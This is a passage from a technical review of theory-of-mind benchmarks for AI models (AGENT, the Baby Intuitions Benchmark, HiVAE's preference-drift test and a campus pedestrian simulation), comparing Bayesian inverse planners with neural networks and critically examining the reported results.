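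In both tests, a model can learn an agent's preferences only from the familiarisation videos. Every test agent therefore counts as new, even if its shape and colour are familiar, so neither test provides a score on seen agents for comparison. The tests measure how much accuracy a model loses when the situation is also new.

### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses 8,400 short 3D animations of four scenarios, in which a ball, cone or cube walks, jumps or climbs towards objects.

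| Scenario | Familiarisation | Surprising test video |
|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent always goes to the same one of two objects | It goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | The agent takes an efficient route past an obstacle | The obstacle has gone or changed, but the agent takes the old route |
| Unobserved constraints | The agent jumps or swerves behind a screen | The screen falls and reveals nothing that justified the detour |
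| Cost-reward trade-offs | The agent crosses a medium obstacle for one object, but only an easy one for the other | With both objects available, it chooses the one it had made less effort for |

Each scenario has two to five types of trial, designed to catch shortcuts. In one type of efficiency trial, for example, the surprising agent passes straight through a wall, so a model that simply expects straight paths will get it wrong.

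Shu and colleagues compared a structured model with an unstructured one. The structured model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds each scene in a physics engine. It then proposes a reward for each object and a cost for the force needed to move, and a planner finds the path with the highest reward minus cost. Rewards and costs are more probable if they lead to a path like the observed one:

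P(observed path | physics, rewards, costs) ∝ exp(−0.2 × distance between observed and planned paths)

BIPaCK gets its starting probabilities from the training data and adjusts them for each agent using the familiarisation videos. The unstructured model, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents the agent, objects and obstacles as nodes in a graph. It has to learn from the training videos how agents move and what obstacles do.

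In the main results, both models received the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene. For the unobserved-constraint scenes, their input left out the screen and replaced the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve. For the models, this scenario was therefore closer to another efficiency test than to a test of inferring a hidden obstacle.

Shu and colleagues trained the models on every type of trial under one protocol. Under another, they trained a separate model for each scenario and tested it on a type of trial left out of its training. Under a third, they trained on three scenarios and tested on the fourth. They also asked 300 people to rate a quarter of the test videos. The human row in the table estimates one person's accuracy. Averaging several people's ratings gave 100% accuracy.

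| | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 95% | 91% | 92% | 87% | 91% |
| BIPaCK, trained on all types | 99% | 97% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| BIPaCK, type left out | 98% | 97% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| BIPaCK, scenario left out | 98% | 95% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| ToMnet-G, trained on all types | 84% | 98% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
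| ToMnet-G, type left out | 75% | 66% | 69% | 48% | 65% |
| ToMnet-G, scenario left out | 71% | 65% | 73% | 75% | 71% |

BIPaCK lost 2 points when the situation was new, while ToMnet-G lost 25 or 19 points. With 480 test pairs, this difference is too large to be due to chance. ToMnet-G did worst on agents that passed through walls, ranking only 5% of the pairs correctly when that type was missing from its training.

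Some of ToMnet-G's drop in accuracy may be due to a lack of varied training data. The cost-reward scenario has only two types of trial, so leaving one out meant training on the other alone. ToMnet-G scored 48% in that case, but 75% after training on the three other scenarios and no cost-reward trials.

BIPaCK's small loss is also weak evidence about its mental-state variables, because a bridge or ramp absent from the training videos isn't new to a physics engine. A model with the same engine and planner might keep most of its score without learning anything about individual agents. The results on trials with a low wall support this. BIPaCK's score dropped most on these trials, where it had learned the wrong costs and expected the agent to walk round the wall instead of jumping. Shu and colleagues report that in such cases its performance would have fallen by a further 10–15% if it had ignored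 the familiarisation videos. The rest of its accuracy on those trials came from the planner, the physics and the costs it had learned from other agents.

The goal-preference trials isolate the mental-state variables better. In two of the four types, the less-liked object is harder to reach in the test video, so a model can get the answer from the obstacles alone. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both after full training. In the other two types, both objects take the same effort to reach, and only the agent's preference matters. ToMnet-G scored 57% and 67% on these, while BIPaCK scored 97% and 100%. A model can't use physics to work out which object an agent likes, so BIPaCK's lead probably comes from having a separate reward for each object. But a program that counted the agent's visits to each object would also get these trials right, and the comparison doesn't include one.

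In the cost-reward scenario, the agent reaches each object once during familiarisation, so the model has to infer the preference from how much effort the agent was willing to make, not from the number of visits. When both objects were equally easy to reach at test, BIPaCK scored 90%, 88% and 83% under the three protocols, and ToMnet-G scored 82%, 48% and 55%. These trials are the best test of whether a model can infer desires, but built-in knowledge of physics also helps, because a model without it has to learn how much effort each obstacle takes. Telling ToMnet-G how much effort each route takes would have separated the advantage of knowing physics from that of inferring desires.

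Shu and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour from hand-written waypoints and movements rather than with BIPaCK's planner, so the model had to handle some mismatch. But they designed the agents to be efficient, as BIPaCK assumes. Independent checks are also lacking. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) report in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* that they tried to rebuild the AGENT models from the published description and found it extremely difficult. They knew of no other paper that had used the test by then.

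### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, show simple shapes moving around a small maze from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and one test trial. Whereas AGENT has many different splits between training and test, BIB has only one. Models train on four simple tasks:

- An agent crosses the maze to a single object (10,000 episodes).
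- An agent repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects, both right beside it (10,000 episodes).
- A new agent replaces the original one partway through, with a single object nearby (4,000 episodes).
- An agent enclosed by a green barrier uses a key to remove it, then goes to an object (4,000 episodes).

The test episodes combine these skills in ways that the training episodes never do. In the Preference test, for example, an agent chooses between two distant objects. The training episodes show agents walking to a single object and agents choosing between two objects beside them, but never an agent that has to walk to the object it chooses. The fixed split keeps such walks out of every model's training data. With many splits, some would have included them, and a model could have succeeded by matching the test to similar examples.

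| Test | What the model should find more surprising |
|---|---|
| Preference | After two objects swap places, the agent goes to its usual place instead of its usual object |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent goes to the object it used to avoid, compared with a new agent doing so |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to its less-liked object when both are within reach, compared with when the other is walled off |
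| Efficiency: path control | The agent repeats an old detour that it no longer needs |
| Efficiency: time control | The agent takes a detour that lasts as long as the efficient route in the paired video |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | An agent that used to be efficient takes a detour, compared with one that was always inefficient |
| Instrumental: no barrier | The agent fetches the key although there is no barrier |
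| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | The agent fetches the key although the barrier blocks nothing |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | The agent fetches the key when its object is accessible, compared with when the barrier blocks it |

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks based on ToMnet. Two of them, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict the agent's next move from video frames and past moves. BC-MLP processes the past moves separately, while BC-RNN processes them in order. The third, Video-RNN, predicts the next frame of the video.

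The structured model came a year later. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gave each agent its own preference distribution over objects and its own efficiency, which plays the same role as β in the lawn example. Their model, HBToM, treats all preferences as equally likely at first. After an agent has gone to object A in all eight familiarisation trials, the formula from the café example, with two options and α = 1, gives:

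P(next goal is A) = (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

If the agent then goes to B, the probability that B is its goal rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a shift of about 0.9. If it goes to A, the shift is only about 0.1. A classifier converts the size of the shift into a plausibility rating, with the boundary at about 0.5. The model rates shifts in the agent's estimated efficiency the same way, and also checks for actions it can't explain at all.

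The same calculation applies to the multi-agent test. A new agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each object, so the shift when the agent goes to B is only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the familiar agent. For inaccessible goals, a hand-written rule removes any walled-off object from the agent's options.

Two further neural networks followed. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, which uses attention to relate parts of different frames to one another. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling built IRENE, which uses a graph network to encode the scene and a transformer to encode the familiarisation trials.

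| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Path control | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Time control | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
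| Irrational agent | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| No barrier | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Inconsequential barrier | 55.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 91.9% | 52.4% | 97.0% |
| Blocking barrier | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 83.5% | 99.7% |

All the networks learned that agents take short paths, but the first three learned little about individual agents. BC-RNN and Video-RNN tended to predict that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. BC-MLP scored well below chance on Preference because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place.

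The video transformer did much better on Preference, and almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. It also learned accidental patterns from the training data. In the training episodes with a barrier, the key was always next to the agent, so the agent picked it up at once. Hein and Diepold found that in the instrumental tests, the transformer often predicted that the agent would be at the key after one step, even though the key was usually far away.

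A model can score higher by using a shortcut than by understanding the task better. Training IRENE only on agents that cross the maze to a single object raised its average on the three instrumental tests by about 16 points. This training included no removable barriers, and the model presumably predicted that every agent would go straight to its object, which is correct in most of the instrumental tests.

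### Does IRENE connect preferences to agents?

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude from the multi-agent score that IRENE can bind preferences to specific agents. This is hard to reconcile with its chance-level score on Preference. In Preference, the agent's usual object is always in roughly the same place during familiarisation, while in the multi-agent test the objects move around. IRENE might therefore track preferences for objects but fail when the usual object is no longer in its usual place.

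Alternatively, IRENE may be responding to the new agent itself. The new agent appears only in the expected video, so any consistent response to an unfamiliar shape would move the score away from 50%. One altered version of IRENE received only the spatial relations between neighbouring things, which often left the agent unconnected to the rest of the scene. It scored 98% on the multi-agent test but only 32% on path control. A model that predicts paths so badly is unlikely to represent what agents want accurately.

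The training experiments suggest otherwise, because IRENE's multi-agent score fell to near chance whenever its training left out either the task with a choice between objects or the task with a change of agent. The network does seem to combine something from both tasks, as the benchmark intended, but these experiments don't show whether that something is a preference. Showing the new agent in both test videos, as some infant studies have done, would help settle this.

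Gandhi and colleagues also tested the Video-RNN on agents and objects with shapes it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell by 12 points on inaccessible goals and 11 on inconsequential barriers, but by no more than 3 on path and time control. Preference and multi-agent scores hardly changed, but they were already at chance. This test is the closest either benchmark comes to comparing seen agents with held-out ones, but the agents differed only in appearance, and the objects changed at the same time.

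### What the models were given

HBToM's lead over the networks is large, but it also had several advantages besides its variables for preferences and efficiency.

| Model | Input | Built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP, BC-RNN | Video frames and the agent's past moves | None about the maze or agents |
| Video-RNN, video transformer | Video frames | None about the maze or agents |
| IRENE | Type, position, colour and shape of everything, and the agent's past moves | Spatial relations, such as "adjacent" |
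| HBToM | Exact positions, identities and moves | Rules for movement, keys and locks; a shortest-path planner; preferences and efficiency for each agent |

Exact positions probably don't explain much of HBToM's lead. IRENE also had exact positions and still scored at chance on Preference, while the video transformer reached 81% from raw frames. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report that a version of HBToM that estimated positions from 3D scenes performed about as well.

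The planner also doesn't seem to explain HBToM's lead on preferences. The Video-RNN and IRENE beat HBToM on both path and time control, where it should have been furthest ahead if knowing the shortest path were its main advantage. Its largest leads over most of the networks were on Preference, the multi-agent test and the irrational agent, which all require the model to remember something about an individual. This is good evidence that separate variables for each agent help.

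The instrumental tests are weaker evidence because HBToM's designers programmed in what keys and locks do, while the networks had to learn it from episodes in which the barrier surrounded the agent instead of the object. The rule for walled-off objects also gives HBToM the answer to the inaccessible-goal test.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned the classifier that HBToM uses to judge what counts as surprising. They used 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible behaviour, which was absent from the networks' training data. Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison for this reason. The tuning may matter less than it seems for Preference, because the shifts of 0.9 and 0.1 already put the two videos in the right order.

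A more basic limitation is that the designers knew which differences between agents the benchmark would test. HBToM has variables for preferences and efficiency, both of which vary between agents in BIB. HBToM's scores show that these variables are enough for the benchmark, but not that the model could handle an agent that differed in some other way. Researchers could measure what the variables contribute by testing a version with the same planner and maze rules in which all agents share one set of preferences, but the published comparison does not include one.

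The networks are also tiny by current standards. The video transformer has about 770,000 parameters, or adjustable weights, and the two BC networks have fewer than a million each. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what a large model could learn from the same episodes.

### How infants did

A near-perfect score on BIB does not mean that a model has an infant's expectations. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), 11-month-olds watched BIB videos online. In the main experiment, with 47 to 49 infants per task, they looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of the six tasks. They expected agents to pursue an object instead of a place, and efficient agents to remain efficient.

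In the other four tasks, the difference in looking time was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that infants had no expectations. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have taken a rearranged maze for a different place, or failed to understand how the key worked. But the benchmark's designers chose the correct answers in those tasks by extending findings from other studies, so HBToM's scores on those tasks measure agreement with the designers.

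The networks differed from the infants even on Preference, where BC-MLP predicted that the agent would return to a place and the other two baselines made no clear prediction. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites this difference as a reason to build infants' understanding of goals into AI models.

### False beliefs

Neither AGENT nor BIB originally tested false beliefs. Shu and colleagues left them out because infants show simpler abilities first, and Gandhi and colleagues described them as a natural extension. BIPaCK and HBToM have no variable for beliefs, and both plan as if the agent knows the layout of the scene. Their results are therefore evidence about modelling desires explicitly, but can't show whether modelling beliefs explicitly helps.

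*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to BIB that adds tests of beliefs. During familiarisation, there are two rooms, and an agent always finds its object in the same one. In the test, a second agent moves the object to the other room. In the False Belief task, the first agent is away during the move, like Sally in the Sally-Anne test, and should go to the old room. In the True Belief task, it watches the move and should go to the new room.

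The True Belief task detects models that pass the False Belief task only because they expect the agent to repeat its habit. Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict video frames. It did better than earlier networks on BIB but poorly on their new tasks overall. They didn't run HBToM on the new tasks because it depends on task-specific knowledge and would need more engineering to represent what each agent has seen.

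## HiVAE: the same agents after their preferences change

AGENT and BIB test models on new agents. An agent the model has already seen can also become hard to predict if its preferences change, as Ana's do when she becomes a vegan. Doering and colleagues tested this case with HiVAE, a neural network that predicts where a simulated pedestrian is going. HiVAE has layers called "belief", "desire" and "intention", but no part of its training ties them to real mental states. Doering and colleagues called this a critical limitation in their February 2026 workshop paper and asked other researchers for ideas on fixing it.

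### How HiVAE works

HiVAE receives a campus map and the path a pedestrian has walked so far. One network encodes the path as a list of numbers, another does the same for the map, and a third merges the two lists. The result passes through a stack of three variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers from which it can rebuild it. A variational autoencoder produces a range for each number and randomly draws a value from it.

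The belief layer works from the merged list alone. The desire layer also receives the belief layer's numbers, and the intention layer receives the numbers from both. A final network reads all three sets and gives a probability to each of the 3,185 points on the map. Training minimises the sum of three terms, in which the two weights w set how much the second and third terms count:

total loss = goal loss + w₁ × KL loss + w₂ × reconstruction loss

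The goal loss is the log loss for the pedestrian's destination. The KL loss keeps each layer's numbers close to a preset distribution, and the reconstruction loss is low when the layers keep enough information to rebuild their input. The layers' names have no effect on training.

The 100 pedestrians are simulated on a map of a real campus. Each has a preference distribution over destinations such as dining halls and dormitories, and makes 1,000 trips by the shortest path. The simulation does not model beliefs, so the belief layer has none to represent.

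Doering and colleagues trained the models on 70% of each pedestrian's trips and tested them on the other 30%. All 100 pedestrians are therefore seen agents, and the study has no score for held-out ones. Many test trips may also be copies of training trips, because a shortest-path planner normally gives the same route for the same start and destination.

### The drift test

To change the pedestrians' preferences, Doering and colleagues replaced each one's preference distribution G with a new distribution G′ and simulated 100 new trips per pedestrian. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two had to be above 1:

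KL(G ‖ G′) = Σ G(goal) × ln [G(goal) / G′(goal)]

Ana eats at her favourite café on 80% of days. If her favourite changes from A to C, the divergence is 1.82, which is large enough for the test. If she instead starts visiting all four cafés equally often, the divergence is only 0.67, which is too small. The threshold therefore excludes some changes that would matter a lot for predicting where she eats.

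The table shows Brier scores. Lower is better, and a prediction that spreads probability evenly over the map scores almost exactly 1. BToM is a Bayesian inverse planner of the kind Baker and colleagues developed. Doering and colleagues don't explain how Extended BToM differs from it. The GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process the path one step at a time.

| Model | 25% of path: original | Change | After drift | 95% of path: original | Change | After drift |
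|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.96 | +0.06 | 1.02 | 0.42 | +0.84 | 1.26 |
| Extended BToM | 0.89 | +0.09 | 0.98 | 0.39 | +1.02 | 1.41 |
| GRU | 1.54 | −0.02 | 1.52 | 0.54 | +0.62 | 1.16 |
| LSTM | 1.19 | +0.01 | 1.20 | 0.42 | +0.24 | 0.66 |
| ToMnet | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| HiVAE | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0.13 |

The paper's text gives some of these changes with the opposite sign from the table. It puts Extended BToM's change at −1.02 and HiVAE's at about −0.03, and describes HiVAE's as a mild improvement. But a fall of 1.02 from 0.39 would give a negative score, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The text probably subtracts the new score from the original, while the table does the reverse. Either way, HiVAE got slightly worse after the drift.

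### A small change can accompany a poor score

ToMnet's score barely changed, and Doering and colleagues treat a change near zero as a sign of robustness. But at 95% of the path, ToMnet had the worst original score of the six models, so it had less accuracy to lose. The LSTM's score worsened by 0.24 at that point and was still slightly better than ToMnet's after the drift. Ranking the models by change alone would favour ToMnet, even though the LSTM would better predict these pedestrians near the end of their walks.

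ToMnet's small change is also hard to interpret. The original ToMnet, designed by Rabinowitz and colleagues, takes an agent's past episodes as input. Episodes from before the drift would mislead it about the agent's new preferences, while later ones would help it adapt. Doering and colleagues don't report which kind it received, if any.

HiVAE's stability has a simpler explanation. It receives no past episodes and, as Doering and colleagues note, treats all agents identically, so it has no record of any individual's preferences that could go out of date. Suppose Ana switches from café A to café C and a colleague switches from C to A. A model that isn't given their identities would receive the same mixture of trips as before. The drift test can affect such a model only through changes in the population as a whole, and the paper doesn't report how much the overall popularity of each destination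 changed.

### Why the Bayesian models got worse

After the drift, BToM's score at 95% of the path worsened by 0.84, to 1.26. Doering and colleagues had expected no change, because BToM infers the goal from the current path and learns nothing about past preferences. A score of 1.26 is worse than BToM would get by spreading its probability evenly over the destinations, so it must often have put most of its probability on wrong destinations when the walk was nearly over.

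At least one of BToM's assumptions must have failed badly on the new trips. If they had all been correct, its probabilities would have been accurate, and accurate probabilities have an expected Brier score below 1 however hard the task is. The new destinations may also have been harder to tell apart, which could explain part of the result.

Outdated preferences don't explain the pattern well either. Doering and colleagues attribute the largest changes to models that rely heavily on learned priors, especially Extended BToM. But a wrong prior should worsen the score most early in a walk, when the path offers little evidence to correct it. Extended BToM's score worsened by only 0.09 at 25% of the path, then by 0.28 at 50%, 0.59 at 75% and 1.02 at 95%.

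The way pedestrians choose routes may have changed along with their preferences. The four models that got much worse at 95% of the path had gained the most from seeing more of it, while ToMnet and HiVAE had gained little. Doering and colleagues mention a newer version of the simulator, in which pedestrians choose among the five shortest paths instead of always taking the shortest, but they don't say which version produced the drifted trips. If it was the newer one, the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Fresh trips with the original preferences, made with the same version as the drifted trips, would have isolated the effect of the new preferences.

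### Is HiVAE's score too good?

HiVAE's Brier score is 0.104 after a quarter of the path and 0.102 after 95% of it, so seeing more of the path hardly helps. That would make sense if the first quarter nearly always revealed the destination. If q is the true probability of each destination given what the model has seen, no predictor can have an expected score below 1 − Σq². Since Σq² is never larger than the largest q, a score of 0.10 after a quarter of the path is possible only if the most likely destination has an average probability of at least 0.9 at that point.

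A quarter of a walk seems unlikely to make a stranger's destination that certain. Doering and colleagues write that the early part of a path may fit several destinations. In their later campus study, with only 24 destinations, even the inverse planner was right on at most about 40% of trips at the halfway point. That simulation had different preferences and routes, so the comparison is rough.

Memorised routes could explain a good score on the original trips, but the GRU, LSTM and ToMnet could have memorised the same routes, and none scored better than 0.86 at that point. Information about the destination may also have reached HiVAE by accident, for example if the test gave part of the network the complete path. The paper doesn't describe the test in enough detail to rule this out. HiVAE's scores should be treated with caution until someone reproduces them.

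The same problem affects a test in which each pedestrian walks past their least-preferred destination on the way to their favourite. Most of the models gave the nearby destination a higher probability as the pedestrian approached it, but HiVAE's probability stayed low. Doering and colleagues conclude that HiVAE uses a pedestrian's past preferences. But HiVAE can't do this if it treats all pedestrians identically. The probability may have stayed low because HiVAE learned that some destinations are unpopular with everyone, or because its forecast depends very little on the path.

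The significance test doesn't help much. Doering and colleagues compared HiVAE with Extended BToM on ten trips using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size. HiVAE did better on all ten (p < 0.01). But the test set contained 30,000 trips, and they don't report how they chose these ten or how many pedestrians made them. They describe Extended BToM as the next-best model, although ToMnet scored better at 25% and 50% of the path. All ten trips also came from the original data, so the test doesn't show how the models handle the drift. The researchers could have calculated the change in score for each of the 100 pedestrians and compared those changes between models.

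### Layers named after mental states

Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that programmers give to parts of a program before showing that the parts do what the names imply. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that such names still mislead the public and can influence how experts think about their systems. McDermott suggested using a label like "G0034" and then trying to convince others that the part does what the original name would have implied. HiVAE's three layers have not yet been shown to do what their names imply.

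Mathematical results give reason to doubt that they would. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that, without suitable assumptions about the model and the data, no method can guarantee that a network's internal variables match the separate causes behind the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that two models with different internal variables can generate exactly the same data.

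For example, suppose one number represents how much a student likes a café and another represents how confident the student is that it is open. Suppose also that, across students, the two numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve. A second model could use their sum and difference, rescaled to follow that curve too. These would also be independent, and the second model could produce the same walks, but neither of its numbers would represent a desire or a belief. The theorem concerns training without labels, whereas HiVAE's training includes the correct destination as a label. But the final network takes all three layers as input, so the destination label doesn't determine which layer should hold which information.

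Stacking the layers doesn't guarantee a meaningful order either. In *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) proved that in a perfectly trained stack of variational autoencoders, the layer closest to the data can reproduce the data without the others. When they trained a three-layer stack on images of digits, almost all the variation in the images came from the top layer. HiVAE is also trained to predict destinations, so it may use its layers differently. Doering and colleagues report that three layers worked better than one or two, but give no figures. Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that the layers represent beliefs, desires and intentions, because it could come from the additional parameters.

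Doering and colleagues propose three additions to the training. Paths that lead to the same destination would have similar numbers in the desire layer, the belief layer would predict observable features of the environment, and the intention layer would predict the pedestrian's next few waypoints. Predicting waypoints suits the intention layer reasonably well. Training the desire layer this way could conflate preferences with goals, because two people with opposite tastes may go to the same café on a given day. The belief proposal has a more serious problem, because observable features are facts. A layer trained to predict them would learn what is true instead of what the pedestrian thinks is true, and would fail in the same way as the children who pointed to where Sally's marble really was.

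Labels for the true mental states would give the layers a definite target, and the group's later model uses them. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites evidence that a layer can predict its labels accurately and still pass on other information that helps with the final task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for this by shuffling the labels among the training examples and retraining the model. If the final predictions depend only on what the labels mean, their accuracy should fall to chance.

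This check isn't possible for HiVAE, which has no such labels to shuffle. Its layers have names but no assigned meaning, so it counts as unstructured when comparing structured and unstructured models. Even if its low scores are correct, they are not evidence that explicit beliefs and desires help a model handle changed preferences.

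## A campus simulation with new preferences and new false beliefs

Doering and colleagues described their model in November 2026, nine months after HiVAE. Unlike HiVAE, it is trained on what each simulated pedestrian actually wants and believes. They tested it on seen and held-out pedestrians, with both familiar and new false beliefs for each group, so the study covers all four cells of the two-by-two design.

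### How the pedestrians choose

The campus has 24 places, four for each of six activities: going to class, eating, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Each pedestrian picks an activity, then a place for it that they think is open, and walks there by a nearly direct route. Pedestrians have preferences among the activities and among the places for each activity.

The 15 training pedestrians come from five character types. The studious type, for example, wants to study on an average of 48% of trips and to socialise on 3%. For the 15 held-out pedestrians, Doering and colleagues drew new settings for both levels of preference, independently of the five types. This makes the test harder than ToMnet's third experiment, in which the held-out agents had the same four possible favourites as the training agents.

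Every place is open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. The table numbers the places for each activity from 1 to 4.

| Pattern | Used in | Places falsely believed closed |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Training | None |
| B1 | Training | Study 1, 2, 3 |
| B2 | Training | Food 1, 2, 3 |
| B3 | Training | Exercise 1, 2, 3 |
| B4 | Training | Social 1, 2, 3 |
| B5 | Training | Study 1, 2; food 1, 2 |
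| B6 | Training | Exercise 1, 2, 3; social 1, 2 |
| B7 | Training | Class 1, 2, 3; study 1, 2 |
| BH0 | Test only | Study 1, 3; exercise 1, 2, 3 |
| BH1 | Test only | Food 1, 2, 4; social 3, 4 |

BH0 combines closures from training. BH1 is harder because no training pedestrian thought food 4 or social 4 was closed. Under B2, a pedestrian who wanted to eat always went to food 4, the only food place left. Under BH1, the only one left is food 3, so a model that learned to predict food 4 whenever the other places seem closed will be wrong. The published accuracies pool the two patterns, so a good score on BH0 could hide a poor one on BH1.

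Most trips would have the same destination with or without the false beliefs. If a pedestrian liked all 24 places equally, a false belief that five were closed would change its destination on 5 trips in 24, or 21%. In the training patterns, pedestrians believe that 3.25 places are closed on average, which would change the destination on 13.5% of trips. A model could therefore do well on new belief patterns without representing beliefs.

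### BDIBottleneck and AuxContext

The main model, BDIBottleneck, has three encoders, one each for ten past walks, five recent walks and the current path. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding of 64 numbers. From the past walks, the network predicts how much the pedestrian likes each of the 24 places. From the past and recent walks together, it predicts the probability that the pedestrian thinks each place is open. A final network, the goal head, receives these 48 predictions and the embedding of the current path, and assigns a probability to each destination. It does not receive the embeddings of the past walks directly.

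Training minimises the sum of three losses:

total loss = destination loss + desire loss + 5 × belief loss

The destination loss is a log loss, and the desire loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preferences. The belief loss is a log loss over the 24 places, in which places the agent believes are closed count five times as much as the others because they are rare. The network needs the true beliefs and desires only for training, and at test time it infers them from the walks.

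Three other networks serve as controls.

| Model | Receives past walks | Trains on belief and desire labels | Input to the destination forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalPredictor | No | No | Path embedding |
| ContextGoalPredictor | Yes | No | Embeddings of past walks and path |
| AuxContext | Yes | Yes | Embeddings of past walks and path |
| BDIBottleneck | Yes | Yes | Predicted desires and beliefs, and path embedding |

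AuxContext is the most important comparison because it has the same encoders, labels, loss weights and training schedule as BDIBottleneck. If BDIBottleneck did better only because it had more informative labels, AuxContext should do equally well.

### Accuracy in the four cells

The table shows how often each model's most probable destination was correct after half the path. The networks' scores are averages over three training runs.

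| Model | Seen agents, familiar beliefs | New agents, familiar beliefs | Seen agents, new beliefs | New agents, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count only | 12.3% | 15.4% | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| GoalPredictor | 28.0% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| ContextGoalPredictor | 31.5% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| AuxContext | 31.5% | 27.5% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| BDIBottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
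| Informed Bayesian planner | 34.8% | 40.4% | 34.0% | 39.8% |

With familiar beliefs, the gap between seen and new agents halfway along the path is 0.2 points for BDIBottleneck and 4.0 for AuxContext. This difference doesn't depend on measuring at the halfway point. At ten points from 10% to 100% of the path, BDIBottleneck's gap ranges from −1.8 to 2.2 points and AuxContext's from 1.7 to 5.1.

Doering and colleagues conclude that the labels account for part of BDIBottleneck's advantage. With familiar beliefs, however, adding labels alone made almost no difference. Averaged over the ten path lengths, AuxContext, which had labels, scored 32.7% on seen agents and 29.5% on new ones, while ContextGoalPredictor, which had none, scored 32.5% and 29.9%. BDIBottleneck scored 38.0% and 38.2%. The labels seem to have helped only when the forecast had to pass through them.

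One explanation is that the bottleneck makes it harder to memorise individuals. Both networks whose goal heads take the raw embeddings of past walks as input did worse on new pedestrians at every path length. With only 15 pedestrians in the training set, such a network can learn to recognise each one from ten past walks and store where that pedestrian tends to go, as the café model did with Ana. Late in the path, past walks even reduced accuracy. At 90% of the path, GoalPredictor, which receives no past walks, predicted the goal correctly on 50.6% of new pedestrians' trips, compared with 46.0% for AuxContext.

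This would support the case for structure, but the benefit might come from how narrow the bottleneck is instead of what its numbers mean. Compressing the past walks into any 48 numbers could prevent some memorisation, and the study has no control with 48 unlabelled numbers.

An earlier experiment had that control but lacked one like AuxContext. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and to identify the species from those predictions. In one test, each species had its own kind of background in the training photographs and a different one in the test photographs. The networks trained on attribute labels misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, while a network with an equally narrow layer and no attribute labels misidentified 63%. Koh and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that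 many species share each attribute, so the networks see it against many backgrounds. In the campus simulation, many pedestrians likewise share a liking for the same café. This similarity makes it more plausible that the labels matter there as well as the layer's width, although Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on which concepts the network learns and what changes at test time.

### The loss behind a gap of nearly zero

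The new pedestrians seem easier to predict than the seen ones. The informed Bayesian planner, which served earlier as an approximate ceiling, is 5.6 points more accurate on them, and the visit count is 3.1 points more accurate. BDIBottleneck, however, is no more accurate on the new pedestrians than on the seen ones.

| Accuracy minus the planner's, at half the path | Seen agents | New agents | Change |
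|---|---|---|---|
| BDIBottleneck, familiar beliefs | +1.5 | −4.3 | −5.8 |
| AuxContext, familiar beliefs | −3.3 | −12.9 | −9.6 |
| BDIBottleneck, new beliefs | +0.4 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| AuxContext, new beliefs | −5.5 | −11.0 | −5.5 |

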